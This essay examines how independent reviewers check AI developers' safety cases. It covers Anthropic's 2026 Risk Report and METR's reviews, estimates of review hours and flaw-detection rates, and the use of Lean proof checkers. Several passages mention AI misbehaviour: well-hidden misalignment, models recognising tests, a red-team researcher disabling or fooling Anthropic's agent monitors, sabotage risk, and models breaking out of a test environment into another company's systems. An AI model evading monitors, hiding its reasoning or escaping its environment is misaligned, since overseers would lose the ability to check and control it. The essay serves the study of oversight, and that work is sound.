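The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues for that rating through eight numbered claims, listed in the report's table of contents. Most of them fit into a grid that separates "pervasive" misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour nearly everywhere, from "context-dependent" misalignment, which would appear only in certain situations.

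| Kind of misalignment | How likely or harmful it is | Whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Claim 2: expected harm is low | Claim 5: likely |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Claim 4: expected harm is low | Claim 5: likely |
| Unknown, pervasive | Claim 3: very unlikely to exist | Claim 6: somewhat likely |
| Deliberately engineered by someone | Claim 8: risk is low | (no separate claim) |

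The other two claims apply to the whole grid. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen. Claim 7 serves the same purpose as W0 in M's safety case, which stated that there were only two ways to reach the model. Like W0, claim 7 is short for what it has to establish, at about two pages.

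The grid helps a reviewer see where the argument is most vulnerable. If a model had severe pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about, the argument would depend on claim 6 alone, which Anthropic rates as only "somewhat likely" to hold and covers in less than a page. The argument therefore relies heavily on claim 3, which takes up 12 pages and has four sub-claims. These are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarially designed training, the way Anthropic trained these particular models, and the results of its alignment assessment.

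Each of the four sub-claims is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but claim 3 is that it is "very unlikely". That inference can be sound if the sub-claims are at least partly independent, but they may not be. Experience with earlier models is presumably reassuring because nobody found severe misalignment in them, and the alignment assessment is reassuring for the same reason. If Anthropic's methods can't detect well-hidden misalignment, both sub-claims fail. A reviewer with little time could reasonably start with this inference.

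The report also lists its limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also contains Claude's review of the misalignment argument.

METR has published reviews of two of the August report's three main arguments, those on misalignment and automated research. The reviews don't cover the third, on chemical and biological weapons. That section discloses a gap in safeguards that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes as the most serious disclosure in the report.

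### A light review and a deep one

The October review of the misalignment section relied on a single document, Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

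So this agreement depended mostly on a small part of the argument, Claim 1, on covert capabilities. It depended much less on the claims about alignment and safeguards that fill the grid. Limited capability is also the reason most likely to stop holding, since the company's business is to build more capable models. A review like this one gives a developer some assurance about the models it covers but very little about the next.

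Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which gave them the impression that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider who read the whole public version would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring, and could not have known it.

In November METR published a much deeper investigation into how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had shared a private version of its risk report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Such a threshold is meant to be crossed before the risk becomes high, so a company can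 be right that the risk is low and still fail to notice that its models have crossed the threshold.

Outside readers cannot easily judge what this agreement rested on. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers progress faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to read it too. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement in interpreting the evidence as well as its honesty in describing it.

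Both reviews arrived late. The November review appeared 16 weeks after the date the report applies to, a delay that would have taken up nearly all of DeepMind's four months. METR had already published results for a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September.

### Access, vetoes and embedded reviewers

The reviewers of the DeepMind paper could publish freely because they had seen no confidential information. METR's access has come with varying conditions. Before publishing the pilot review, METR had to let Anthropic check it for confidential information, and Anthropic changed nothing. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic could then edit, and METR approved the final text. In October, Anthropic could veto the whole review or redact any part of it, and did neither. In November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose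 that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information.

A right of veto matters even if the developer never uses it. Readers don't hear about reviews that a company has blocked, so the published ones may be more favourable than the rest, and a reviewer who wants to publish has a reason to soften the wording. METR says it changed none of its conclusions in October. The November terms are better for readers, although the redactions were much heavier than in the pilot. The deeper access probably led to the heavier redactions, since a reviewer who sees more secrets will base more of the findings on them.

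Under an arrangement that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, six METR employees received company equipment and a place to work in Anthropic's offices. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore wants evaluators who understand its systems about as well as it does.

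Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, and others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, but METR's experience supports the argument. Training pressure on written reasoning arises during development, and a reviewer working alongside the people who run the training would be more likely to hear about it without having to guess the right question.

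Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access. An embedded team's tests are especially hard for others to repeat, because the evidence may never leave the developer's premises.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. As evidence of closeness, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties might have to decline the audit.

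METR's record gives some support to each side. In May it said that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, and in October it said that the report could not confidently rule out misalignment. A captured reviewer would be unlikely to publish such criticism. But METR agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk in all five of these reviews. The risk may have been low each time, but outsiders can't easily tell, especially in November, when they could not see most of the key evidence. Social ties would probably do the most damage in this situation, where the evidence is ambiguous and nobody else can repeat the reviewer's judgement.

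Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have a regulator's legal powers. METR can publish its disagreement, which may embarrass Anthropic, but METR can't delay a release, and Anthropic could end the arrangement.

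## Deciding whether the argument fits the reviewers available

Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic, but nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many people it would take to check one of the company's risk reports thoroughly. Anyone commissioning a review can make a rough estimate from the report. The estimate may be wrong by a factor of several, but it can still show, for example, that two people won't finish the review in six weeks.

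### Estimating the hours

The estimate needs three counts: the pages, the claims, and the pieces of evidence that somebody should test instead of only reading about.

hours = (readers × pages ÷ pages read per hour) + (claims × hours per claim) + (tests × hours per test)

The misalignment section of Anthropic's 186-page August report has eight numbered claims and eight numbered sub-claims, 16 in all. The other two sections set out their arguments less formally. If each contains about 12 claims, the report has about 40.

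The effort per claim is the hardest figure to estimate. The six people who reviewed DeepMind's safety case spent about four person-months on one round, or 600 hours at 150 hours a month. That argument has about seven main claims, depending on how one counts. If reading takes 40 hours, the remaining 560 come to 80 hours per claim. An experienced team with help from the developer should need less.

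The best guide to how long a test takes is a pilot that *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic, about 110 hours, producing one piece of evidence. The employee attacked part of the system that monitors the company's AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, though the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Reading a description of the monitors would probably not have revealed these vulnerabilities.

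| | Light | Middle | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people read 186 pages | 74 hours (5 pages an hour) | 149 hours (2.5 pages an hour) | 372 hours (1 page an hour) |
| Check 40 claims | 320 hours (8 each) | 800 hours (20 each) | 3,200 hours (80 each) |
| Test evidence at 110 hours a test | none | 550 hours (5 tests) | 1,100 hours (10 tests) |
| Total | 394 hours | 1,499 hours | 4,672 hours |
| Person-months | 2.6 | 10 | 31 |
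| People needed to finish in six weeks | 2 | 7 | 21 |

The reading speeds come from code review, ordinary mathematical refereeing and the close reading of a very long proof. The heavy estimate is 12 times the light one, and two thirds of the difference comes from the hours per claim. It would therefore help to time the reviewers on three or four typical claims before fixing a budget. The middle estimate seems the most realistic. Treating the report as three arguments, each needing as much work as DeepMind's, gives a similar figure of 12 person-months.

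Anthropic plans to issue a risk report every three to six months. On the middle estimate, reviewing them all would take 3.3 full-time people if reports came every three months and 1.7 if they came every six. Two people could keep up with the six-month schedule, but each review would take them about five months, so they would finish shortly before the company published the next report.

METR's reviews of the August report were quicker than that, but each covered only one section. The report came out on 14 August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written the next day. Jurkovic and colleagues published their light review of the misalignment section 67 days after the report, and METR published its review of the section on automated research after 83 days. If Anthropic had been issuing reports every three months, the next would have been due nine days after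 the second review.

Doubling the length of an argument can more than double the work, because reviewers also have to check how the claims affect one another. Forty claims form 780 pairs, and 80 claims form 3,160. In most pairs, the two claims are unrelated, but suppose that one pair in ten needs two hours of attention and that each claim needs 20 hours by itself. The work then rises from 956 hours for 40 claims to 2,232 for 80, which is about 2.3 times as much.

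METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report shows why links between claims matter. METR directed its doubts about hidden reasoning at Anthropic's second claim, about concealment. Those doubts also weakened the third claim, about the model's goals, because some of the evidence for it came from tests that the model might have recognised without writing anything down. Someone who had reviewed only the third claim could easily have missed the problem.

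### What length does to confidence

Suppose that an argument has 200 steps and needs every one of them. Each step has a 1% chance of containing a flaw, and the review finds 70% of flaws. The chance that a particular step has a flaw and the review misses it is 1% × 30%, or 0.3%. The chance that no flaw survives anywhere is

(1 − 0.01 × 0.30)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

So if 99% of an argument's steps are sound and reviewers find most of the flaws, the argument is only slightly more likely than not to be free of flaws after the review. Reviewers would have to find about 97% of flaws to raise that chance to 95%.

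| Detection rate | Chance that no flaw survives, 50 steps | Chance that no flaw survives, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 61% | 13% |
| 30% | 70% | 25% |
| 70% | 86% | 55% |
| 90% | 95% | 82% |
| 97% | 99% | 94% |

Cutting the argument from 200 steps to 50 helps about as much as raising the detection rate from 70% to somewhere above 90%, and it is probably much easier. This only works if the developer finds a simpler argument, because merging four steps into one long sentence leaves just as much that could be wrong.

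The 55% is the chance that no flaw survives review, which differs from the chance that the system is safe. The system can be safe even if the argument has a flaw, and flawless reasoning can rest on false test results. The 1% error rate per step is an assumption, since nobody has measured how often the steps of a real safety case are wrong. If the rate were 5%, the chance that no flaw survives a review that catches 70% of them would fall to about 5%.

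The calculation assumes that a flaw in one step doesn't change the chance of a flaw in another, and that the reviewers' chance of catching each flaw doesn't depend on whether they caught the others. Real flaws tend to cluster, like the repeated inference in one of the aviation safety cases. If the 200 steps came in 40 groups of five, with the steps in each group all sound or all flawed, and the reviewers caught or missed each group's flaws together, the chance that no flaw survives would be 89%. The average number of flaws would be the same as before, but they would occur in groups of five, in fewer arguments.

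The result changes much more when steps back each other up. Suppose the 200 steps form 100 pairs, and either step in a pair is enough to support the conclusion. Undetected flaws then matter only if both steps in a pair have one, and the chance that every pair holds is over 99.9%. This is why engineers like two separate lines of evidence for an important claim.

That figure falls quickly if the two lines of evidence share a weakness. If one undetected flaw in ten comes from a source that spoils both steps of a pair, such as a mislabelled set of test data, the figure drops to about 97%, and the argument's chance of failing rises from less than 0.1% to roughly 3%. A reviewer who has to choose should usually look for what the two lines have in common rather than reread each one.

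### Estimating what the reviewers missed

These calculations need a detection rate, and the best-known measurements come from medical journals whose editors planted errors in manuscripts. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the BMJ had already accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and 221 responded. Those who responded commented on an average of two of the eight weaknesses, and 16% mentioned none.

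In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues invented a drug trial with ten major and 13 minor errors, and 203 reviewers for an emergency medicine journal assessed it. Those who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, and those who recommended acceptance found 17%. About two thirds of all the reviewers failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions, which is the kind of flaw that would matter most in a safety case.

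Training reviewers may not help much. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) gave 607 BMJ reviewers papers with nine major planted errors each. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper. Some then attended a workshop or worked through a training package, but this made little difference to how many errors they found in later papers.

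All three studies suggest a detection rate of roughly 25% to 35% for major errors. Paid safety reviewers with several weeks should do better than unpaid referees who probably spent a few hours. The referees were also advising an editor, so some may have stopped listing errors once they had enough to reject the paper. But there seems to be no comparable study of safety case reviewers, and a 70% detection rate is a hopeful assumption until somebody measures it. At 30%, a 200-step argument has about a 25% chance of having no flaws left after the review. Reaching a combined detection rate of 97% would take ten such reviewers, even if their misses were independent.

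Planting flaws measures how well reviewers find them. A manager can estimate how many real flaws remain in a particular document from the overlap between two reviewers' lists, as with the aviation safety cases. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose that reviewer A finds 12 flaws and reviewer B finds ten, with four in common. The estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap:

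total ≈ (12 × 10) ÷ 4 = 30

The reviewers found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different flaws between them, so about 12 remain unseen.

This estimate is very sensitive to the overlap. It would be 40 with three flaws in common and 20 with six. Somebody therefore has to decide carefully whether two differently worded comments describe the same flaw. The reviewers must also write their lists before talking to each other, since any hint they exchange inflates the overlap and makes the document look better than it is.

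The estimate is usually too low because some flaws are hard for every reviewer to find. The method assumes that B is as likely to find a flaw that A missed as one that A caught. Suppose the document has 60 flaws. Each reviewer has a 50% chance of finding each of the 15 easy flaws and an 8% chance of finding each of the 45 hard ones. On average, each reviewer will find about 11 flaws, and about four of these will be found by both. The overlap method will again estimate a total of about 30, which implies that the reviewers missed about 12 flaws when they actually missed about 42.

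Reviewers cannot find some flaws from the material supplied. Neither reviewer of M's safety case could have found the miscounted refusals without the log, so that flaw would never have affected the overlap however many reviewers read the document. Two people with the same training may also share a mistaken belief about what counts as good evidence, which can lead them to make the same mistakes, called common-cause errors. Reviewers with very different interests can instead make the estimate too high, as probably happened in the aviation cases. The overlap estimate is best used as a warning that the review should continue when the estimate is high. A low estimate is weak evidence that the document is sound, and planting a few hard flaws would be a better test.

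### Reducing the work

Two reviewers have about 450 hours between them in six weeks. If both read the August report at 2.5 pages an hour, they have about 300 hours left. That would be enough to check eight of the 40 claims at 20 hours each, test one piece of evidence, and spend 30 hours writing up the results. They would read the other 32 claims without checking them. The review may still be worth having, but its value depends heavily on which eight claims they choose.

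Reviewers who can check only a few claims would naturally choose the ones the conclusion depends on most. Developers could help by identifying them. METR complained that the pilot report did not make clear how much weight each source of evidence carried, and asked Anthropic to state which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers decide for themselves which parts are weakest before they see the developer's assessment. This is sensible because a developer who has misunderstood the risk will probably also misjudge which claims matter. Concentrating on a few claims leaves the apparently minor ones untested, and it does not help reviewers find a danger that the document omits.

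Dividing the argument into modules, as the nuclear regulator does by subject, shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total hours much. The reviewers of the DeepMind case did this on a small scale when two of them each took one branch of the argument, checked every element of its logic, and then criticised the other's work. The swap was a way to catch mistakes within each branch that took little effort.

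The boundaries between modules are again the weak points. DeepMind's safety framework has separate categories for misuse, misalignment and AI research, and the reviewers pointed out that none of them covers a person misusing a model that is also misaligned. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) similarly object to assessing models in isolation, because risk also depends on the surrounding software, the hardware and how the company makes decisions. A modular review needs at least one person assigned to read the modules together, and the budget should include that person's time.

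Reviewing only what has changed since the last report can save even more work when most of the text stays the same, but according to Mowshowitz almost all of the August report's 186 pages contained meaningfully new material. An unchanged claim can also become false because the model has changed. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor for earlier experience to be reassuring. METR, which had private information about the differences in scale and training, thought they might be too large for that experience to support much confidence.

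A developer can make reviews of changes safer by listing in advance what must stay true for the old conclusion to hold. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 had such a list for later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) mostly approved of it but wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale. A rival with weaker safeguards might give the model more opportunities for sabotage than it had at Anthropic. A reviewer comparing two versions of the text would miss this change because it would not appear in either version.

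Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks and recommend new reviews after major releases or serious incidents. Reviewers can help their successors by recording what changed, as METR (2026) did in an appendix comparing its original and updated reviews of Anthropic's February risk report.

Sampling saves the most time when the evidence consists of many similar items. If 60 randomly chosen test records are all correct, a reviewer can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 of the rest are wrong. But if a safety case cites 60 different experiments and one of them is fatally flawed, a random sample of ten has only a 17% chance of including it, so it is better to choose which experiments to check by their importance.

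What a reviewer finds in a sample should also affect how much more they check. Anthropic told METR privately that one of its experiments on Opus 4.6, which tested whether the model could carry out harmful side tasks unnoticed, had methodological problems. The problems probably made the model look more capable than it was, so correcting them would have been good news about the model. METR still became slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems. That reaction seems right, and a reviewer with time left could respond by examining a few more experiments.

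Reviewers should also ask about items that could not have entered the sample. Anthropic automatically scanned the model's training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power, but the scan failed on 4% of the tasks. Staff then checked those tasks by hand to see whether they were more worrying than the rest. Without that check, a sample of the scan results would have missed the tasks that had something odd about them.

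Sending an unclear case back early saves more hours than any of these methods. Suppose four people spend a week on a first reading, or 150 hours in total. If the top claim is undefined or the description of the system is missing, they can stop there instead of spending another 1,350 hours on a document that will have to change. The DeepMind reviewers lacked the close contact with the company to do this. An early rejection leaves all the evidence unchecked, though, and doesn't show whether the system is dangerous. It also works only if the developer can't release the model until the case is improved. Otherwise, the developer can treat the rejection as the end of the review and release the model anyway.

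Reviewers can also ask the developer questions privately, which is much faster than investigating each point independently. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report, and dropped or downgraded several objections after reading the replies. However, METR often had to take the answers on trust, and readers of the public report cannot see them.

### Who will do the reviews

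Demand for reviewers is about to rise. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed with the White House to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. All six had signed a White House accord on AI in September. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for an independent board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

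The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the other deadlines is also awkward, because the auditors have to be in place a month before the standards they would presumably check. None of the published commitments requires a company to write a safety case, so an auditor might spend the first months reviewing procedures without examining any argument that the models are safe.

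The law creates some demand too. Charnock and colleagues cite an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their models. Auditing compliance and testing models are different jobs from reviewing a safety case. A company could comply with its own safety framework even if the argument in its risk report was weak, and an evaluator could test a model well without reading the report. But employers will compete for many of the same people to do all three jobs.

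Nobody seems to have counted those people. If each of the six companies published two reports a year as long as Anthropic's, reviewing them would take about ten full-time reviewers on the middle estimate, and quarterly reports would take 20. On the heavy estimate, those figures are 31 and 62. These numbers are small compared with financial auditing, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But if all six reports came out on the same day and the reviews were due within six weeks, the work would take 40 people at once, even on the middle estimate. Staggering the companies' deadlines would take almost no extra resources and would let the same reviewers work on several reports.

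Finding even ten suitable people may be difficult. The DeepMind review needed four kinds of expertise, which few people combine. People with recent experience of frontier models have often worked for the companies that need reviewing. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for anyone moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. This would protect independence but further shrink the supply of reviewers in the short term.

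The existing organisations are already busy. METR says that between March and June 2026 it assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, evaluated a new OpenAI model before release, reviewed Anthropic's work on automated research, and published several studies of its own. In July and August, staff from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators had too much material to analyse themselves, so they had to delegate a substantial part of it to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

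Brundage and colleagues call for auditing organisations to grow quickly without lowering their standards, and propose accrediting auditors and creating a body to oversee them. They sort audits into four levels according to how little the auditor has to take on trust. In January 2026, the best existing practice reached only the lowest level, and the top two were not yet feasible. The highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain from such growth, but the shortage they describe is consistent with how thinly METR's staff have had to spread their time.

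A company can meet the 31 December deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor has no one free to do the work. Its board should ask how many hours the auditor has budgeted, how many claims those hours will cover, and who will do the checking. If the auditor has budgeted 400 hours for an argument with 40 claims, the board can expect a careful reading and about a day's thought on each claim, but no independent tests. The board could then pay for more people, ask for a shorter argument, or postpone the decision that depends on the review.

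## Handing inference steps to a proof checker

Reviewers who are short of time can leave some of an argument's steps to software. A proof checker is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from stated rules. It applies the same rules to the last step as to the first, so length is much less of a problem for it than for a tired reader. But it does only the first of the four checking jobs, establishing whether each step follows.

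### A ten-line proof

Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). Below is a simplified version of M's safety case in Lean. For brevity, its conclusion is that nobody will use M to write malware, which is a stronger claim than that the risk is acceptably low.

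```
 1  theorem no_misuse
 2      (App Theft Misuse : Prop)
 3      (w0 : Misuse → App ∨ Theft)
 4      (c1 : ¬App)
 5      (c2 : ¬Theft) :
 6      ¬Misuse := by
 7    intro m
 8    cases w0 m with
 9    | inl a => exact c1 a
10    | inr t => exact c2 t
```

- **Line 1** names the theorem.
- **Line 2** introduces three statements that could be true or false: somebody gets malware from M through the app, somebody gets it from a stolen copy, and somebody uses M to write malware at all.
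- **Lines 3 to 5** are the premises. If there is misuse, it happens through the app or through theft (W0). It doesn't happen through the app (C1) or through theft (C2).
- **Line 6** is the conclusion, that there is no misuse. The proof starts after "by".
- **Line 7** supposes that there is misuse after all and labels that assumption m. The proof now has to reach a contradiction.
- **Line 8** applies W0 to m, which leaves two cases, the app and theft.
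- **Line 9** deals with the app, which contradicts C1.
- **Line 10** deals with theft, which contradicts C2. No cases remain, so the proof is complete.

If somebody adds the training service to line 3 as a third route, Lean rejects the proof until they also add a premise that rules that route out. But Lean can't suggest the third route, because it treats the names only as labels and would accept the same proof about burglars, doors and windows.

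### Accepting a proof that nobody has read

Lean expands lines 7 to 10 into a complete proof in a more basic language and passes it to the kernel, the small part of the program that its verdicts depend on. The rest of Lean only helps people write proofs. If that part or the proof's author makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the result, so it doesn't matter whether an expert, an amateur or an AI model wrote the proof.

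Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, accepted the answer to one of the biggest open problems in optimisation without looking at the proof, because the result came with a Lean certificate.

Someone who skips lines 7 to 10 still depends on the kernel, the axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof), the definitions of the terms, and lines 2 to 6, which state what the proof establishes. The axioms are easy to check because a single command lists the ones a proof uses. A human needs to read the definitions and lines 2 to 6. No kernel can detect a specification gap, which is a difference between what somebody formally proved and what people needed to be true.

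### Bugs in the kernel

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false, AI-assisted Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition, which could therefore be used to prove anything, including false statements. The developers posted a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

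The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel in another programming language. It exploited both Lean's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, which nanoda's developers had fixed a week earlier. Nanoda didn't share Lean's bug, but a third checker, lean4lean, did because it had copied that part of Lean's design, which makes the shared bug a common-cause error.

Six days before the Collatz fix, the developers repaired another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Faults outside the kernel can also mislead people. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes how a bug in the way Lean split up text made it display a nonsensical proof of the theorem marked as checked.

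Lawrence Paulson, who has worked on rival proof checkers for decades, doubts that second kernels help. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he said he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one missed. He also thinks Lean's kernel does too much. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system specialising in cybersecurity had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda had caught all of them. Those bugs came from a deliberate search rather than from false proofs in circulation, but they suggest that a second kernel does stop some errors.

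Since October, Lean has come with four extra proof-checking kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, under close supervision from the developer Joachim Breitner. That proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and the official Lean kernel checked it, so it isn't fully independent of the program that the new kernel is meant to back up. Still, a false proof would now pass only if it triggered different bugs in several programs at once. In a safety case, kernel errors are probably the reviewer's smallest concern.

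### Statements that did not say what was meant

Mistakes in the statement are harder to deal with, because every kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean, which counts zero as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

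That mistake would come to light quickly, since nobody can prove a false statement with a sound kernel. A statement that is accidentally easy to prove is more dangerous. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) gives a deliberate example based on Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. Instead of requiring the sum of the primes to equal the even number, Karazoupis's version requires the sum minus the number to be zero. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 = 0, and the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for 20 and every larger even number. All six kernel checks accepted the proof, but testing the statement on actual numbers exposed the flaw at once.

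Honest authors make milder versions of this mistake. The website Artificial Wasteland audited 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but the site's *The Footprint Moved* reports that 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. No checker had examined those statements.

### From the Kepler conjecture to AI-written proofs

Hales started the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2003 because the referees of his original proof could not certify the computations. The project, Flyspeck, finished in August 2014, and the paper describing it has 22 authors. Hales estimates that the project took about 20 work-years and produced a proof of about 500,000 lines. Checking one large family of inequalities took around 5,000 hours of processor time. The team used two proof checkers, HOL Light and Isabelle, and the final theorem in HOL Light assumes a result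 proved in Isabelle. A reader therefore has to confirm that this result means the same thing in both systems, as at any boundary between modules.

AI has since made formal proofs far cheaper. Anthropic's formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines and took 11 days. The mathematics was already known, and the AI translated it into Lean and filled in the details. In other cases AI produced both the mathematics and the formal proof. What Lean checked varies a great deal:

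| Result | Released | What Lean checked |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | 4 September 2026 | The whole theorem |
| Navier–Stokes equations (OpenAI) | 8 September 2026 | Breakdown of smooth motion when an outside force acts on the fluid |
| Lech's multiplicity conjecture (OpenAI) | October 2026 | One corollary from the paper, not the conjecture |
| Classification of the finite simple groups (Axiom) | By November 2026 | The whole theorem, given about 5,600 lines of definitions |
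| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture (OpenAI) | 24 November 2026 | The disproof |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture (OpenAI) | 4 December 2026 | Nothing at first, because nobody had run the code |

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture says that, on a shape with flat sides in any number of dimensions, someone walking along the edges can get from any corner to any other in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. OpenAI's 57-page paper proves that for some shapes the number of steps grows faster than any polynomial. Kalai ran a public project on the problem in 2010 that failed to settle it (*The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, 2026). According to Huiberts, the smallest shape in the proof has about 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, so nobody could build an example and count the steps, and the only way to check the result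 is to check the reasoning.

The entry for Lech's conjecture is not unusual. OpenAI published 722 papers in October, and Xena counted 290 results with Lean code. In about 38 of these (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume so. The Poincaré entry has a simpler problem. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture*, reports that the published formal proof had never been run, so no kernel had checked its steps.

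Lean can also confirm a theorem without confirming the written proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) that OpenAI's formal proof on Navier–Stokes does not follow the written one. An AI that has to produce a proof Lean accepts is free to change the argument. The theorem is still proved, but the check does not show that the 166 pages people are reading are correct. Similarly, a developer could attach a formal proof to a safety case whose written argument is different, and reviewers could mistakenly believe that the written argument had been checked.

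### What the seL4 proof assumes

Engineers used proof checkers on real products long before AI could help. The best-known example is seL4, the core, or kernel, of an operating system (unrelated to the kernel of a proof checker). It keeps programs on one computer from interfering with each other. Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Sydney announced in 2009 that they had proved its code does what its specification says.

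seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, and the proof took about 200,000 lines in Isabelle. The proof cost about 20 person-years, including the tools that the team had to develop. At 200 lines an hour, one person could have read the C code in about 44 hours, so the proof took roughly 800 times as long as a careful reading. It also found far more than a reading would have. The proof work exposed 144 bugs in the C code, while testing had found 16.

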